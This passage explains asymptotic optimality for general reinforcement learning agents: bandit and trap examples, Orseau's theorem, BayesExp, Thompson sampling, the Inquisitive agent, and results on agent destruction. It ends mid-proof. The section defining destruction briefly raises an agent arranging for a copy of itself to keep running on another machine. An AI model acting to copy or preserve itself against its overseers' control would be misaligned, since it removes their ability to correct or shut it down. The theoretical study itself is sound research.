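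*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a two-armed bandit whose arms pay out on 2/3 and 1/3 of pulls. Under geometric discounting, a strongly optimal agent must pull the better arm with a probability that approaches 1. A weakly optimal agent only needs the better arm's share of all pulls to approach 1. Lattimore and Hutter chose the weak form because they believe an agent must be allowed some serious errors to learn its environment.

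### Exploring for a whole horizon, again and again

An asymptotically optimal agent must keep exploring forever. Leike shows this with a class of environments in which a better path becomes available late. In a version with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1/2, the effective horizon is 7 steps.

Action β always gives a reward of 1/4, and action α normally gives 0. In environment νₖ, however, if the agent takes α seven times in a row, starting at step k or later, the seventh α gives a reward of 1, and so does every α that follows without a break. In one further environment, ν∞, α always gives 0.

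Once the path is open, taking α from now on has value 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, and taking β has value 0.25. An agent that stops after six α's has learned nothing, because all the environments give the same rewards up to that point. Seven unrewarded α's starting at step t show that the path was not open at step t, but it may open at step t + 1.

If the agent makes its last full attempt at step t, it receives the same percepts in the environment whose path opens at step t + 1 as in ν∞. It never finds the path in that environment, and its gap is at least 0.28 at every later step. So it has to explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon.

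In ν∞, all this exploration is wasted. An agent about to take α seven times and then return to β has a value of 0.12, which is 0.13 less than if it stayed with β. The four forms differ in whether they allow an endless series of such losses.

### Deterministic agents and the strong form

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, for any computable discount function. Their proof goes as follows for γ = 0.9.

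1. In environment μ, the action "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" always pays 0. The optimal value is 1/2.
2. If a deterministic agent is about to take "down" three times in a row, its value is at most 0.9³ · 1/2, or about 0.36, so the gap is at least 0.13. A strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often in μ. Let T be a step after which it never does.
3. Environment ν is identical to μ up to step T. After that, the third "down" in a row pays 1, and so does every later "down".
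4. The agent gets the same percepts in ν as in μ, so it behaves the same way and its value after step T is never more than 1/2. Always taking "down" has value 0.81, which leaves a gap of at least 0.31 forever.

For other discount functions, the run of "down" actions has to be just long enough to account for more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight.

The proof does not work for agents that choose actions at random, because such an agent need not know in advance that it is about to take "down" three times. Suppose it takes "down" at step t with probability 1/∛t, independently each time, until that action gives reward 1. At step 1,000 this probability is 1/10, so the agent's expected loss is at most 0.05, and the expected loss goes to zero as t grows. The probability of three "downs" in a row is about 1/t. These probabilities add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent takes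 "down" three times in a row after step T, whatever T is. It then finds the reward in ν and takes "down" from then on. Its gap therefore goes to zero in μ and in every version of ν.

In their 2015 table of criteria, Leike and Hutter called strong asymptotic optimality "impossible" without mentioning that the theorem behind this covers only deterministic policies. The label was accurate for their paper, where every policy is deterministic, and Leike stressed the restriction a year later. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent, Inq, that achieves strong asymptotic optimality under geometric discounting by exploring at random.

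A computable deterministic agent cannot be even weakly asymptotically optimal, because an environment can give a reward of 1 only for actions the agent does not take, which makes the gap 1 at every step. An incomputable deterministic agent can be weakly asymptotically optimal, but only if its experiments are rare enough not to take up too much of its time.

### Horizons that grow as fast as the agent ages

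The length of an experiment depends on the discount function. Lattimore and Hutter consider the weights γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)), for which the remaining weight Γₜ is 1/t. Half of the weight remaining at step t lies beyond step 2t, so an experiment that begins at step 1,000 may have to last until about step 2,000.

They show that with these weights no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. "Up" again gives a reward of 1/2, while "down" now gives 1/4. Suppose that, for infinitely many values of t, the agent takes "down" from step t to step 2t. Its gap is more than 1/16 during the first half of each such stretch. That half makes up a quarter of all steps up to 2t, so the average gap over those steps is more than 1/64. Since this happens infinitely often, the agent is not weakly asymptotically optimal in this environment.

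If the agent instead makes such experiments only finitely often, then in some environment a later experiment would have led to a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never discovers this, and its gap remains about 1/8 or more. The agent has to explore for a whole horizon to find the reward, but exploring that long keeps the average gap from converging to zero.

Leike reports a more general theorem that Lattimore proved in 2013. A deterministic policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments only if the ratio of the effective horizon to the agent's age tends to zero. The discount function e^(−√t)/√t meets this condition. For ε = 0.05, its horizon is about 6% of the agent's age at step 10,000 and 0.6% at step 1,000,000.

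### A Bayesian agent makes its last attempt

A Bayes-optimal agent explores only when it expects to gain from it, and in many environments it eventually loses that expectation permanently. Cohen and colleagues give a small example with γ = 0.9. Action β always gives a reward of 1/2. In environment νᵢ, action α gives a reward of 0 before step i (counting from 0) and 1 from step i on, and in ν∞ it always gives 0.

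The agent gives ν∞ a prior weight of 1/2 and each νᵢ a weight of 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)), so the weights of ν₀, ν₁ and ν₂ are 1/4, 1/12 and 1/24. If it never tries α, its value is 0.5. If it tries α at step 0 and returns to β for good unless α pays, its value is

1/4 · 1 + 3/4 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875.

So a Bayes-optimal agent explores at some point early in its life. Now suppose it tries α at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out ν₀ to ν₁₀₀ and raises the posterior weight of ν∞ to 102/103. The remaining 1/103 belongs to environments in which α starts to pay later. Even if α already paid in all of them at the next attempt, the value of trying again would be at most

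102/103 · 0.9 · 0.5 + 1/103 · 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than the 0.5 from staying with β. Rewards from β are the same in every environment, so they never change this calculation, and the agent never tries α again.

The last attempt can come much earlier than step 100. After a failure at step s, the environments that may still give a reward have a combined weight of 1/(s + 3), and another attempt is worthwhile only if that weight is greater than 1/11. Any failed attempt at step 8 or later is therefore the agent's last.

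If α starts to give reward 1 at step 1,000, the agent keeps collecting 1/2. Agent A's schedule would do better here, because it tries α at every power of two and so finds the reward at step 1,024. But the Bayesian agent has made no error by its own beliefs. The environment that changes at step 1,000 had a prior weight of about one in two million, and after the failure at step 100 the agent expects to lose less than 0.005 by never trying α again. The agent still isn't asymptotically optimal, because that criterion applies equally to improbable environments.

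### Orseau's theorem

Laurent Orseau proved, in papers from 2010 and 2013, that no prior keeps a Bayes-optimal agent exploring in the class of all computable environments. For every Bayes-optimal policy, there is an environment in which the gap is exactly 1/2 at every step after some point. Leike gives the following proof.

1. In environment μ, action β pays 1/2. Action α sends the agent down a path without rewards, which eventually leads back to the start. A path that begins at step t is long enough to carry all but a fraction 1/t of the remaining weight. With γ = 0.9 that is 66 steps at t = 1,000 and 132 steps at t = 1,000,000.
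2. Suppose the agent enters such a path infinitely often. Each time, its value in μ is at most 1/t. By on-policy value convergence, the agent's own estimate of its value, V(π, ξ, hₜ), must approach the true value, so at these times it approaches zero too.
3. But the estimate cannot fall that low. Since μ is deterministic and every percept has agreed with it, its posterior weight is at least its prior weight w(μ). Taking β forever has value 1/2 in μ and therefore at least w(μ)/2 in the mixture, and the Bayes-optimal policy is at least as good. If w(μ) is 0.01, for instance, the estimate is never below 0.005 when the agent chooses whether to enter.
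4. So the agent enters the path only finitely often. Let t₀ be a step after which it never does so again, and let ν be the environment that is identical to μ until t₀ and afterwards pays 1 for every α. The agent receives the same percepts in ν as in μ and keeps taking β for a reward of 1/2, although it could have 1.

The environment ν is computable, since a program for it only has to store t₀ and the rules of μ. A gap that stays at 1/2 violates all four forms of asymptotic optimality, including the weak one. This refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

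Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent eventually decides that its current course is good enough. The dogmatic prior can prevent exploration from the first step, but someone has to construct it for that purpose, whereas Orseau's theorem also applies to priors that nobody has tampered with. A better prior may delay the agent's last exploration, but the class still contains an environment that changes afterwards.

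### Hutter's self-optimizing theorem

A theorem in Hutter's 2002 paper seems to contradict Orseau. Suppose there is a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, π₃, … such that, for every environment ν in the class,

V*(ν, hₜ) − V(πₜ, ν, hₜ) → 0 as t grows.

Here πₜ is a policy that takes over at step t, and Hutter calls such policies self-optimizing. By the theorem, if self-optimizing policies exist, the Bayes-optimal policy's gap in the true environment also goes to zero with probability 1, for every positive prior.

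The proof compares averages over the class. The Bayes-optimal policy π has the highest value in the mixture, so the average of its gaps, with posterior weights, is no larger than that of πₜ. One term of this average is its gap in μ, and therefore

w(μ | hₜ) · (V*(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ)) ≤ Σ w(ν | hₜ) · (V*(ν, hₜ) − V(πₜ, ν, hₜ)).

The right side goes to zero by assumption. With probability 1, the posterior weight of μ stays above some positive number, so the gap on the left also goes to zero. For example, if the right side is 0.001 and μ has weight 0.05, the gap is at most 0.02.

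The same history hₜ appears on both sides. To apply the theorem to a Bayes-optimal agent acting on its own, we have to use the history that this agent generates. The policy πₜ must then do nearly as well as possible from whatever position the Bayesian agent has reached, knowing only what that agent has observed. It is not enough that πₜ would have done well had it been in control from the start.

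According to Leike, the theorem has caused "great confusion" because the version in Hutter's 2005 book does not make clear where the histories come from. The 2002 paper does note that the actions of the Bayes-optimal agent are hard to characterize, so one usually has to prove the condition for all possible action histories. Strong asymptotic optimality requires much less, because it concerns only the histories a policy produces itself.

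If another policy explores enough to be asymptotically optimal on its own histories, the theorem shows only that a Bayes-optimal agent would act well after those histories, not that it would explore enough itself. Leike considers letting the agent explore purely for information and switch to the Bayes-optimal policy once that policy's gap is small. But the agent cannot measure the gap without knowing μ, so it cannot tell when to switch.

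The class from Cohen and colleagues' example shows what the condition requires. A policy that takes over from an agent that has not tried α for a long time has to test it again. If γ = 0.9 and α never gives reward, the test lowers the policy's value by 0.05 no matter how late it happens, so the gap of πₜ does not go to zero.

With the discount function γₜ = 1/t², however, a test at step t loses only about 1/(2t) in value. A policy that tests α once when it takes over, and then uses the better action, meets the condition after every history. The Bayes-optimal agent is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in this class. If a test at step 100 fails, the probability that α has started to yield reward by step 250 is about 0.6%. Testing again at step 250 has an expected gain of about 0.003 and an expected loss of about 0.002, so never testing again is no longer optimal.

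Even with a growing horizon, the Bayes-optimal agent is not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. The paths in Orseau's proof get longer as the horizon grows, so the agent always gives up nearly all the available reward when it experiments.

### Ergodic environments and a growing horizon

Hutter applied his theorem to MDPs with finitely many states. He calls an MDP ergodic if at least one policy visits every state infinitely often. This definition is weaker than the earlier one, which concerns every policy, and the two rooms whose connecting door opens from both sides satisfy it.

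In such an MDP, a policy can take over at any time and start learning from scratch. It acts at random for a while, estimates how often each action leads from one state to another, and then follows the best policy for these estimates. No earlier mistake can prevent this, because every state can still be reached. The error of the estimates shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of random steps.

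If the effective horizon grows without bound, the random phase can grow longer while its share of the remaining discount weight goes to zero. With γₜ = 1/t², 100 random steps starting at step 10,000 carry about 1% of the remaining weight, and 1,000 random steps starting at step 1,000,000 carry about 0.1%. These policies satisfy the theorem's condition for every history. A Bayes-optimal agent whose class contains only ergodic finite MDPs is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal for any positive prior.

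Hutter also gives a rate for agents that live for m steps and do not discount rewards. Exploring for m^(2/3) steps balances the loss during exploration against the loss from inaccurate estimates. For m = 1,000,000, the agent explores for 10,000 steps, and both losses are around 1% of the total reward, up to constants that depend on the MDP. In a finite class, the Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well, up to a factor of 1/w(μ).

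Geometric discounting violates the horizon condition. With γ = 0.9, ten random steps account for 65% of the remaining discount weight at any age, so the value lost by starting to learn from scratch does not shrink as the agent gets older. Leike notes that with a bounded horizon, a prior similar to the dogmatic prior can lock a Bayes-optimal agent into inferior behaviour even in ergodic finite MDPs.

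## Agents that achieve asymptotic optimality

A Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring once it no longer expects exploration to increase its reward. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep exploring beyond that point, while losing less and less reward by doing so. Lattimore and Hutter described the first such agent in 2011, for deterministic environments. It acts as if the true environment were the first one on its list that fits the history, and it explores in occasional bursts.

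This works because a single wrong prediction eliminates a deterministic environment. In an experiment by Aslanides, an agent that follows such a list without the bursts had to search a maze for a hidden dispenser that gives a reward on 75% of steps. The agent waited on the first tile for the entire run. The chance of a dispenser failing ten times in a row is only about one in a million, but it is never zero, so the agent never ruled out that it was standing on one. The three agents described below can also learn in environments that involve chance.

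### BayesExp explores when there is enough to learn

Lattimore introduced BayesExp in his 2013 doctoral thesis. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe it as a Bayes-optimal agent with added bursts of exploration. It uses a threshold εₜ that falls towards zero, and it repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the highest expected information gain that any policy offers, which is the amount by which the agent expects its uncertainty about the environment to fall.
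2. If this is more than εₜ, follow the most informative policy for one effective horizon Hₜ(εₜ), regardless of reward.
3. Otherwise, take the Bayes-optimal action.

In the earlier slot machine example, the left arm always pays 0.3, and suppose the right arm always pays either 1 or 0. A Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 never tries the right arm if it assigns only a 4% probability to that arm paying 1. A single pull would reveal which payoff is right, for an expected information gain of 0.24 bits, so BayesExp pulls the right arm once its threshold is below 0.24 bits.

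The falling threshold also makes the agent repeat old experiments. In an earlier example, action α starts to give reward at an unknown step or never does, and a Bayes-optimal agent that tries α without success at step 100 never tries it again. Another try at step 101 would provide only about 0.001 bits of information, because α has hardly had time to change. By step 200 this has risen to 0.044 bits, and it keeps rising towards 0.079. The threshold eventually falls below this amount, and BayesExp tries α again.

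The agent can't spend all its time exploring, because it has a finite amount to learn. If its initial uncertainty is 20 bits, it can expect at most 200 bursts of exploration that each yield more than 0.1 bits. Between bursts, no policy would yield much information, so the agent's forecasts must be fairly accurate for every policy, including those it does not follow. The Bayes-optimal action is then close to optimal in the true environment.

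BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Geometric discounting meets this condition as long as the threshold does not fall too fast. Discounting with γₜ = 1/t² does not, because even rare bursts of exploration would take up most of the agent's time.

BayesExp seeks information rather than surprise. This matters because an agent that seeks improbable percepts can get stuck in front of random noise, which remains unpredictable but teaches it nothing. Aslanides compared the two kinds of agent in a maze that had no special noise source, where they had to learn about each tile separately. After 200 steps, the information-seeking agent had explored 98.8% of the maze on average, while two agents that seek improbable percepts had explored 86.9% and 72.7%.

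### Thompson sampling acts on one guess at a time

In the version of Thompson sampling that Leike and colleagues studied in 2016, the agent draws an environment ρ from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for ρ for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The agent has no separate rule for exploring, but it explores whenever it draws an environment in which an unfamiliar course of action would be best.

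They proved that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment μ. Let π*(μ) and π*(ρ) be the optimal policies for μ and ρ. The proof shows that after enough time, the following chain of inequalities holds with high probability for a small number δ:

V*(μ) ≤ V(π*(μ), ρ) + δ ≤ V*(ρ) + δ ≤ V(π*(ρ), μ) + 2δ.

The agent then loses at most 2δ by acting on ρ. The middle step always holds, because V*(ρ) is the highest value any policy has in ρ. Each of the other two steps fails for a different kind of wrong environment. Suppose the left arm of a slot machine pays 0.3 on average and the right arm 0.6.

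- An environment is too hopeful if it overrates its own optimal policy, for example by giving the left arm an average of 0.9. An agent that draws it pulls the left arm, receives 0.3 on average, and soon gives the environment less weight.
- An environment is too gloomy if it underrates the policy that is truly best, for example by giving the right arm an average of 0.1. An agent that draws it also pulls the left arm, but learns nothing about the right one. The correction comes when the agent draws the true environment and pulls the right arm.
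- An environment is near-correct if it makes neither mistake by more than δ. It may be wrong about many other things, but its optimal policy is nearly optimal in μ.

Thompson sampling eventually discards the gloomy environments that mislead a Bayes-optimal agent forever, because with probability 1 the posterior weight of the true environment μ never shrinks to zero. If that weight stays above 0.05, the agent follows the optimal policy for μ in at least one draw out of 20 on average, however bad μ looks compared with the alternatives. Because the agent keeps following this policy, on-policy value convergence applies to it too.

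The agent must commit to each draw for a whole horizon. In Leike's example of a path that opens late, the agent has to take α seven times in a row to find the reward. If environments with an open path have a combined weight of 0.01, an agent that commits to its draws tries this with probability 0.01 per draw. An agent that draws again at every step needs seven such draws in a row, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun proposed drawing again at every step for general environments in 2010. Their convergence proof requires a finite class and two strong technical assumptions.

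The theorem holds for every discount function, even those whose horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Optimality in mean permits very long experiments as long as they become improbable, so the theorem guarantees less about any single run. Aslanides and colleagues list Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike and colleagues left that question open, and optimality in mean does not imply weak asymptotic optimality.

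### A loss that keeps coming back

Thompson sampling does not reach the strong form. Leike and colleagues' counterexample is a small deterministic environment. At the starting point, the action β always gives a reward of 1/2. Taking the action α instead gives no reward, and β then leads back to the start. Taking α a second time also gives no reward and delays the return further. Two α's in a row are the best choice from step k onwards in the environment νₖ, but never in ν∞, the true environment.

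After its first α in ν∞, the agent should return at once. One unrewarded step followed by 1/2 forever has value γ/2. But Thompson sampling takes the first α only if it has drawn an environment that also recommends the second, and it is committed to that draw. Its value is therefore at most γ²/2, which leaves a gap of at least

(γ − γ²)/2.

With γ = 0.9, this is 0.45 − 0.405 = 0.045.

The gap recurs forever because each failed attempt rules out only the environments in which the path should already have opened. Suppose νₖ has prior weight 1/(2k(k + 1)) and ν∞ has weight 1/2. The environments with a later opening still have a combined posterior weight of 1/102 after a failed attempt at step 100, and 1/1,002 after one at step 1,000. The agent draws such environments less and less often, so its expected gap goes to zero, but with probability 1 it keeps drawing them forever. Leike and colleagues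 expected that drawing a new environment at every step could achieve strong asymptotic optimality under strong assumptions on the discount function.

### The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) solved the problem in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* with an agent that never commits to an experiment. Their Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, usually takes the Bayes-optimal action, but at each step it may instead take an action from an "expedition", a plan for the next m steps that maximizes expected information gain.

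Inq considers expeditions of every length m, including those it could have started up to m − 1 steps ago. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

min(1/(m²(m + 1)), η · G),

where G is the information gain expected from the whole expedition at its start and η is a constant. The first term ensures that the probabilities never add up to more than 1. The second makes the agent explore less as it has less to learn.

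To complete an expedition, Inq has to choose it at random at every step. For a two-step expedition, each choice has a probability of at most 1/12, so the probability of completing it is at most 1/144. For seven steps, it is less than one in 10¹⁸. This makes exploration very slow, but it keeps the agent's value from dropping whenever an expedition begins. In the counterexample to Thompson sampling, suppose Inq has taken the first α and has a 0.01 probability of taking the second instead of returning. Its expected loss from that choice is about 0.00045, compared with 0.045 for an agent that is certain to go on.

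No deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, but this theorem does not apply to Inq, which explores at random. Because its exploration is random, Inq can let the probability of exploring go to zero and still explore infinitely often.

The proof that Inq reaches the strong form has four steps.

1. The prior has finite entropy, so the agent can gain only a finite amount of information in total. (AIXI's weights need a small change for this, from 2^(−K(ν)) to a multiple of 2^(−(1+ε)K(ν)).)
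2. If Inq kept returning to some m-step expedition with a probability above a fixed positive number, it would complete informative expeditions again and again, and its expected information gain would be infinite. So the probability of exploring goes to zero.
3. This means that even the most informative expedition of any given length eventually offers almost no information. The agent's forecasts for every possible course of action over m steps therefore approach the truth.
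4. With a bounded horizon, some fixed m covers almost all of the discount weight at any age. For γ = 0.9, 44 steps cover 99% of it. The Bayes-optimal action is then nearly optimal, and Inq takes it with a probability that approaches 1.

The last step fails if the horizon keeps growing, because accurate forecasts for each fixed number of steps do not guarantee accurate forecasts for a number that grows with time. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, but have not proved it.

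| Agent | When it explores | Form it achieves | Condition on the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | when the expected information gain exceeds a threshold | weak | must grow more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | when it draws an environment that favours unfamiliar actions | in mean | none |
| Inq | at random, more often when it expects to learn more | strong | must be bounded |

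Inq is incomputable, and Cohen and colleagues note that no computable policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class. In smaller classes, such as finite ones, a program can run Inq.

### Experiments in small mazes

Aslanides tested several of these agents with AIXIjs, his software for general reinforcement learning. Each agent starts in a corner of a maze of 10 by 10 tiles and sees only whether the adjacent tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for stepping onto an empty tile and 10 for walking into a wall. A single dispenser, which looks like an empty tile, gives 100 points on 75% of steps. The agent knows the maze's layout but not where the dispenser is, and at first considers every tile equally likely to contain it. Aslanides ran each agent 50 times, typically for 200 steps, with γ = 0.99. To choose an action, the agent simulated 600 possible futures, each six steps long.

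Thompson sampling did much worse than the approximate Bayes-optimal agent. In none of its 50 runs did it find the dispenser before step 50. Aslanides gives two reasons:

- The agent walks to the tile it has drawn and waits there until the next draw. Four failures are enough to make that tile a very unlikely location, since a dispenser fails four times in a row with a probability of only 0.4%, but the agent stays anyway.
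- If it draws a tile more than six steps away, its planner cannot see the reward and the agent does nothing useful.

A longer planning horizon would reduce the second problem but make the first one worse. But Thompson sampling needs less computation, because it plans for one environment at a time. When Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of ten steps, the difference became smaller. Thompson sampling also did better than Q-learning, a standard method that here took a random action 5% of the time. Q-learning's average reward was still negative after 200 steps.

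Cohen and colleagues used the same software to compare Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling, again with 50 runs, γ = 0.99, 600 simulated futures and six-step plans. They set η to 1. In mazes of 10 by 10 tiles, the three agents performed similarly. In mazes of 20 by 20, Inq and BayesExp performed similarly to each other and better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues think this is because the larger maze has more tiles beyond the planner's reach. An agent that seeks information always has a reason to visit the nearest unexplored tile.

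These experiments are better evidence about approximate planning than about asymptotic optimality. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon for ε = 0.05 is 299 steps, and the first six steps carry only about 6% of the discount weight. Exploring a maze well also requires only visiting new tiles, which is easier than testing a long course of action that may yield reward only at the end.

The choice of maze matters too. Aslanides found that two agents that seek improbable percepts collected more reward than the Bayes-optimal agent, which he had not expected and could not explain. The Bayes-optimal agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as any other agent with the same prior only on average over all the dispenser positions it considers possible, and all his runs used the same position. The approximate planner may also have contributed to the result.

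### Exploration potential

BayesExp and Inq try to learn everything about the environment, including facts irrelevant to reward. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a bandit with three equally noisy arms whose average rewards are 0.6, 0.5 and −1. All three arms offer the same amount of information, so an agent that seeks information keeps pulling the third, even though it soon becomes certain that this arm is the worst.

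Leike proposed a measure that counts only the uncertainty relevant to finding a good policy. For each environment ν, it takes the difference between the true value of its optimal policy π*(ν) and the agent's own estimate of that policy's value, and averages these differences with the posterior weights:

EP(h) = Σ w(ν | h) · |V*(ν, h) − V(π*(ν), ξ, h)|.

Here the agent's estimate is the value in the mixture ξ, although Leike also allows other models. In the slot machine example, the left arm always pays 0.3, and there is a 4% chance that the environment is one where the right arm pays 1. The optimal policy for that environment is to pull right, which has value 1 there and 0.04 in the mixture, a difference of 0.96. The optimal policy for the other environment is to pull left, and the agent's estimate of its value is exactly right. The exploration potential is therefore 0.04 · 0.96, or about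 0.038. It stays at that value as long as the agent pulls left, and one pull of the right arm reduces it to zero.

The measure does not depend on the true environment, so an agent can calculate it. Leike proved that the gap of the Bayes-optimal policy in μ is at most

EP(h)/w(μ | h)

plus an error that goes to zero once the agent follows that policy. If the right arm does pay 1, the first term is 0.038/0.04 = 0.96, and the actual gap is 0.7. An agent can thus explore until its exploration potential is low and then gradually switch to the Bayes-optimal policy. It still does not know exactly how small the gap is, because it does not know the weight of the true environment.

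Leike describes the convergence of exploration potential to zero as both necessary and sufficient for asymptotic optimality, but each claim holds only under a condition. Convergence is sufficient if the agent phases out its exploration and ends up following the policy its model recommends. It is necessary only if the optimal policy in each environment is unique in a strong sense, so that no very different policy comes equally close to the optimal value in the long run.

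For example, suppose a slot machine's left arm always pays 1, and its right arm is equally likely to always pay 1 or always pay 0. An agent that always pulls left is optimal in both cases. But in the first case both arms are optimal, so we could choose pulling right as the optimal policy. Because the agent never pulls right, it keeps estimating the value of that policy at 0.5 instead of 1, and the exploration potential stays at 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 forever.

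Leike also tested an agent that always takes the action expected to reduce exploration potential the most. After 10,000 steps on a bandit whose arms pay out on 60%, 50%, 40% and 40% of pulls, its average regret was lower than that of UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, but higher than that of Thompson sampling. Leike warns that this strategy is generally a poor way to collect reward in more complex environments such as MDPs.

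### The price in early reward

Asymptotic optimality requires the agent to find even small improvements, no matter how much reward it loses while searching. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a class of n bandits, each with n + 1 arms. The first arm always gives a reward of 1 − ε. In each bandit, a different one of the other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. All n bandits are equally likely at first.

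Let n = 100 and ε = 0.01. Over 100 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first arm, because trying another arm would lose 0.99 with 99% probability, and finding the best arm would gain only 0.01 per step. Thompson sampling never pulls the first arm, because it is not optimal in any of the bandits. If it samples a new bandit after every pull, it tries about 50 arms before it finds the best one.

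| | Bayes-optimal agent | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret over n steps | εn | about n/2 |
| With n = 100 and ε = 0.01 | 1 | about 50 |
| Expected discounted value, γ = 0.9 | 0.99 | about 0.10 |

If the agent commits to each draw for longer, it loses even more. But once it has found the best arm, it loses nothing further, while an agent that stays with the first arm loses 0.01 at every step, so their total losses are equal after about 5,000 steps. With γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent never switches, so its gap stays at 0.01 and it fails the criterion that Thompson sampling meets.

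Thompson sampling can also miss a quick way to learn. Suppose these bandits had an extra arm that gives no reward but displays the number of the best arm. One pull would replace a search of about 50 pulls. But Thompson sampling never pulls this arm, because an agent that knew its environment would have no reason to. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues discuss this weakness in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*. Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári had already pointed it out for another class of bandits. Agents that explore only actions that might be optimal have the same weakness. BayesExp and Inq would use the display, because they choose their experiments for the information alone.

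The early losses also depend on the prior. If the mixture ξ itself belongs to the class, a designer can give it a weight of 0.999 and divide the rest among the other environments in their original proportions. Percepts never change the weight of ξ, because the other environments together make the same predictions as ξ. The agent then follows the Bayes-optimal policy in 99.9% of its draws, and its Legg–Hutter score can be close to the maximum. The remaining draws eventually provide enough exploration, but this may take a very long time.

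None of the three guarantees limits how long the agent may take to approach optimal behavior. Leike and colleagues write that an asymptotically optimal agent "can be arbitrarily lazy". For example, an agent could repeat a single action for its first million steps, then start Thompson sampling, and still be asymptotically optimal in mean.

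## What asymptotic optimality costs where there are traps

Asymptotic optimality comes out best in Leike's comparison of the eight criteria, but he raises three objections to it. An agent can satisfy the criterion while in a trap, may have to enter traps to satisfy it, and can waste any finite amount of time first.

### A trapped agent counts as optimal

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent only with the best it can still achieve. In the two-action example, an agent that takes α in μ₁ has a gap of 0 from the second step on, because V* is then 0 too. An agent that takes β also has a gap of 0. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, including the policy of an agent that knows it is in μ₁ and takes α anyway.

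In other traps, the agent still has something to learn. Suppose the best possible reward per step is 0.1 inside a trap and 0.9 outside it. An agent that falls in and learns to collect 0.1 at every step meets the criterion, while one that stays outside but keeps collecting 0.85 fails it, even though it gets more than eight times as much reward.

Leike concludes that asymptotic optimality gives the agent no incentive to avoid traps. The agent can even meet the criterion most easily in a trap with constant rewards, because it has nothing left to learn there.

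### Traps that may hide a reward

An asymptotically optimal agent can't keep away from traps, because any of them might contain what Leike calls "hidden treasure". As the philosopher Toby Ord put it to him, "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

Ord's formulation applies when the agent keeps getting opportunities to enter the trap and can never rule out that the best rewards are inside. It is not literally true of every class with traps. In the two-action example, an agent that happens to take β in μ₁ avoids the trap and is still asymptotically optimal. If a reliable sign marked the trap, an agent could avoid it in both environments.

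For example, suppose action β always gives a reward of 1/2. Action α gives a reward of 0 and has a 1% chance each time of destroying the agent, after which all rewards are 0. The best policy is to take β forever. But the class of all computable environments also contains, for every number n, an environment νₙ that behaves the same way until the agent takes α for the nth time, and gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. An agent that gives up on α after n − 1 attempts receives the same percepts in νₙ as in the true environment, but in νₙ it then gets 1/2 forever when it could get 1. To be asymptotically optimal, it therefore has to try α again, however many times it has already done so.

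### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

Cohen and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem about any event that might happen to an agent. An event is a set of infinite histories. It is "accessible infinitely often" if two conditions hold:

- Some situation that a program can recognize from the history occurs infinitely often.
- There are a computable deterministic plan, a number of steps k and a probability ε > 0 such that following the plan for k steps from this situation always causes the event with a probability greater than ε.

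An event that does not meet these conditions "becomes inaccessible". In the example, the situation is that the agent still works, the plan is to take α, k is 1, and ε can be any positive number below 1%.

The paper deliberately leaves destruction undefined. Its theorem needs only some set of histories that count as destruction, such as all those in which the reader would say the agent seems to have been destroyed. Possible definitions include reward 0 forever, or percepts that no longer depend on the agent's actions. But if an agent arranges for a copy of itself to continue on another machine, it is debatable whether losing the original counts. An agent is "incapacitated" if its destruction becomes inaccessible.

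The theorem assumes that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, and that its value in the true environment eventually stays below some fixed number less than 1. Cohen and colleagues call the second assumption the No Heaven Assumption. The agent can still receive reward 1 infinitely often. For example, with γ = 0.9, an environment that gives reward 1 on nine steps out of ten and 0 on the tenth satisfies the assumption, because the value there never exceeds about 0.94. The theorem holds for any discount function with a finite sum.

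The conclusion is that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. In particular, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

### Why the agent tries everything

Most of the proof is devoted to a lemma about exploration. Let C be a recognizable situation that keeps recurring, π any computable deterministic plan, and m any number of steps. The lemma is that, with probability 1, the agent follows π for m consecutive steps starting from C infinitely often. This is stronger than the result in an earlier section that the agent must explore for an entire effective horizon infinitely often, because it covers plans of every length and kind, including very bad ones.

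1. For each n, define an environment ν that is identical to the true environment μ until the agent has completed n such runs of m steps, and pays 1 forever after that. A program for ν needs only a program for μ, a program for π, a test for C and a counter, so ν belongs to the class.
2. Suppose the agent has completed n − 1 runs and infinitely often comes within one step of completing another, but never takes that step. It then receives the same percepts in ν as in μ.
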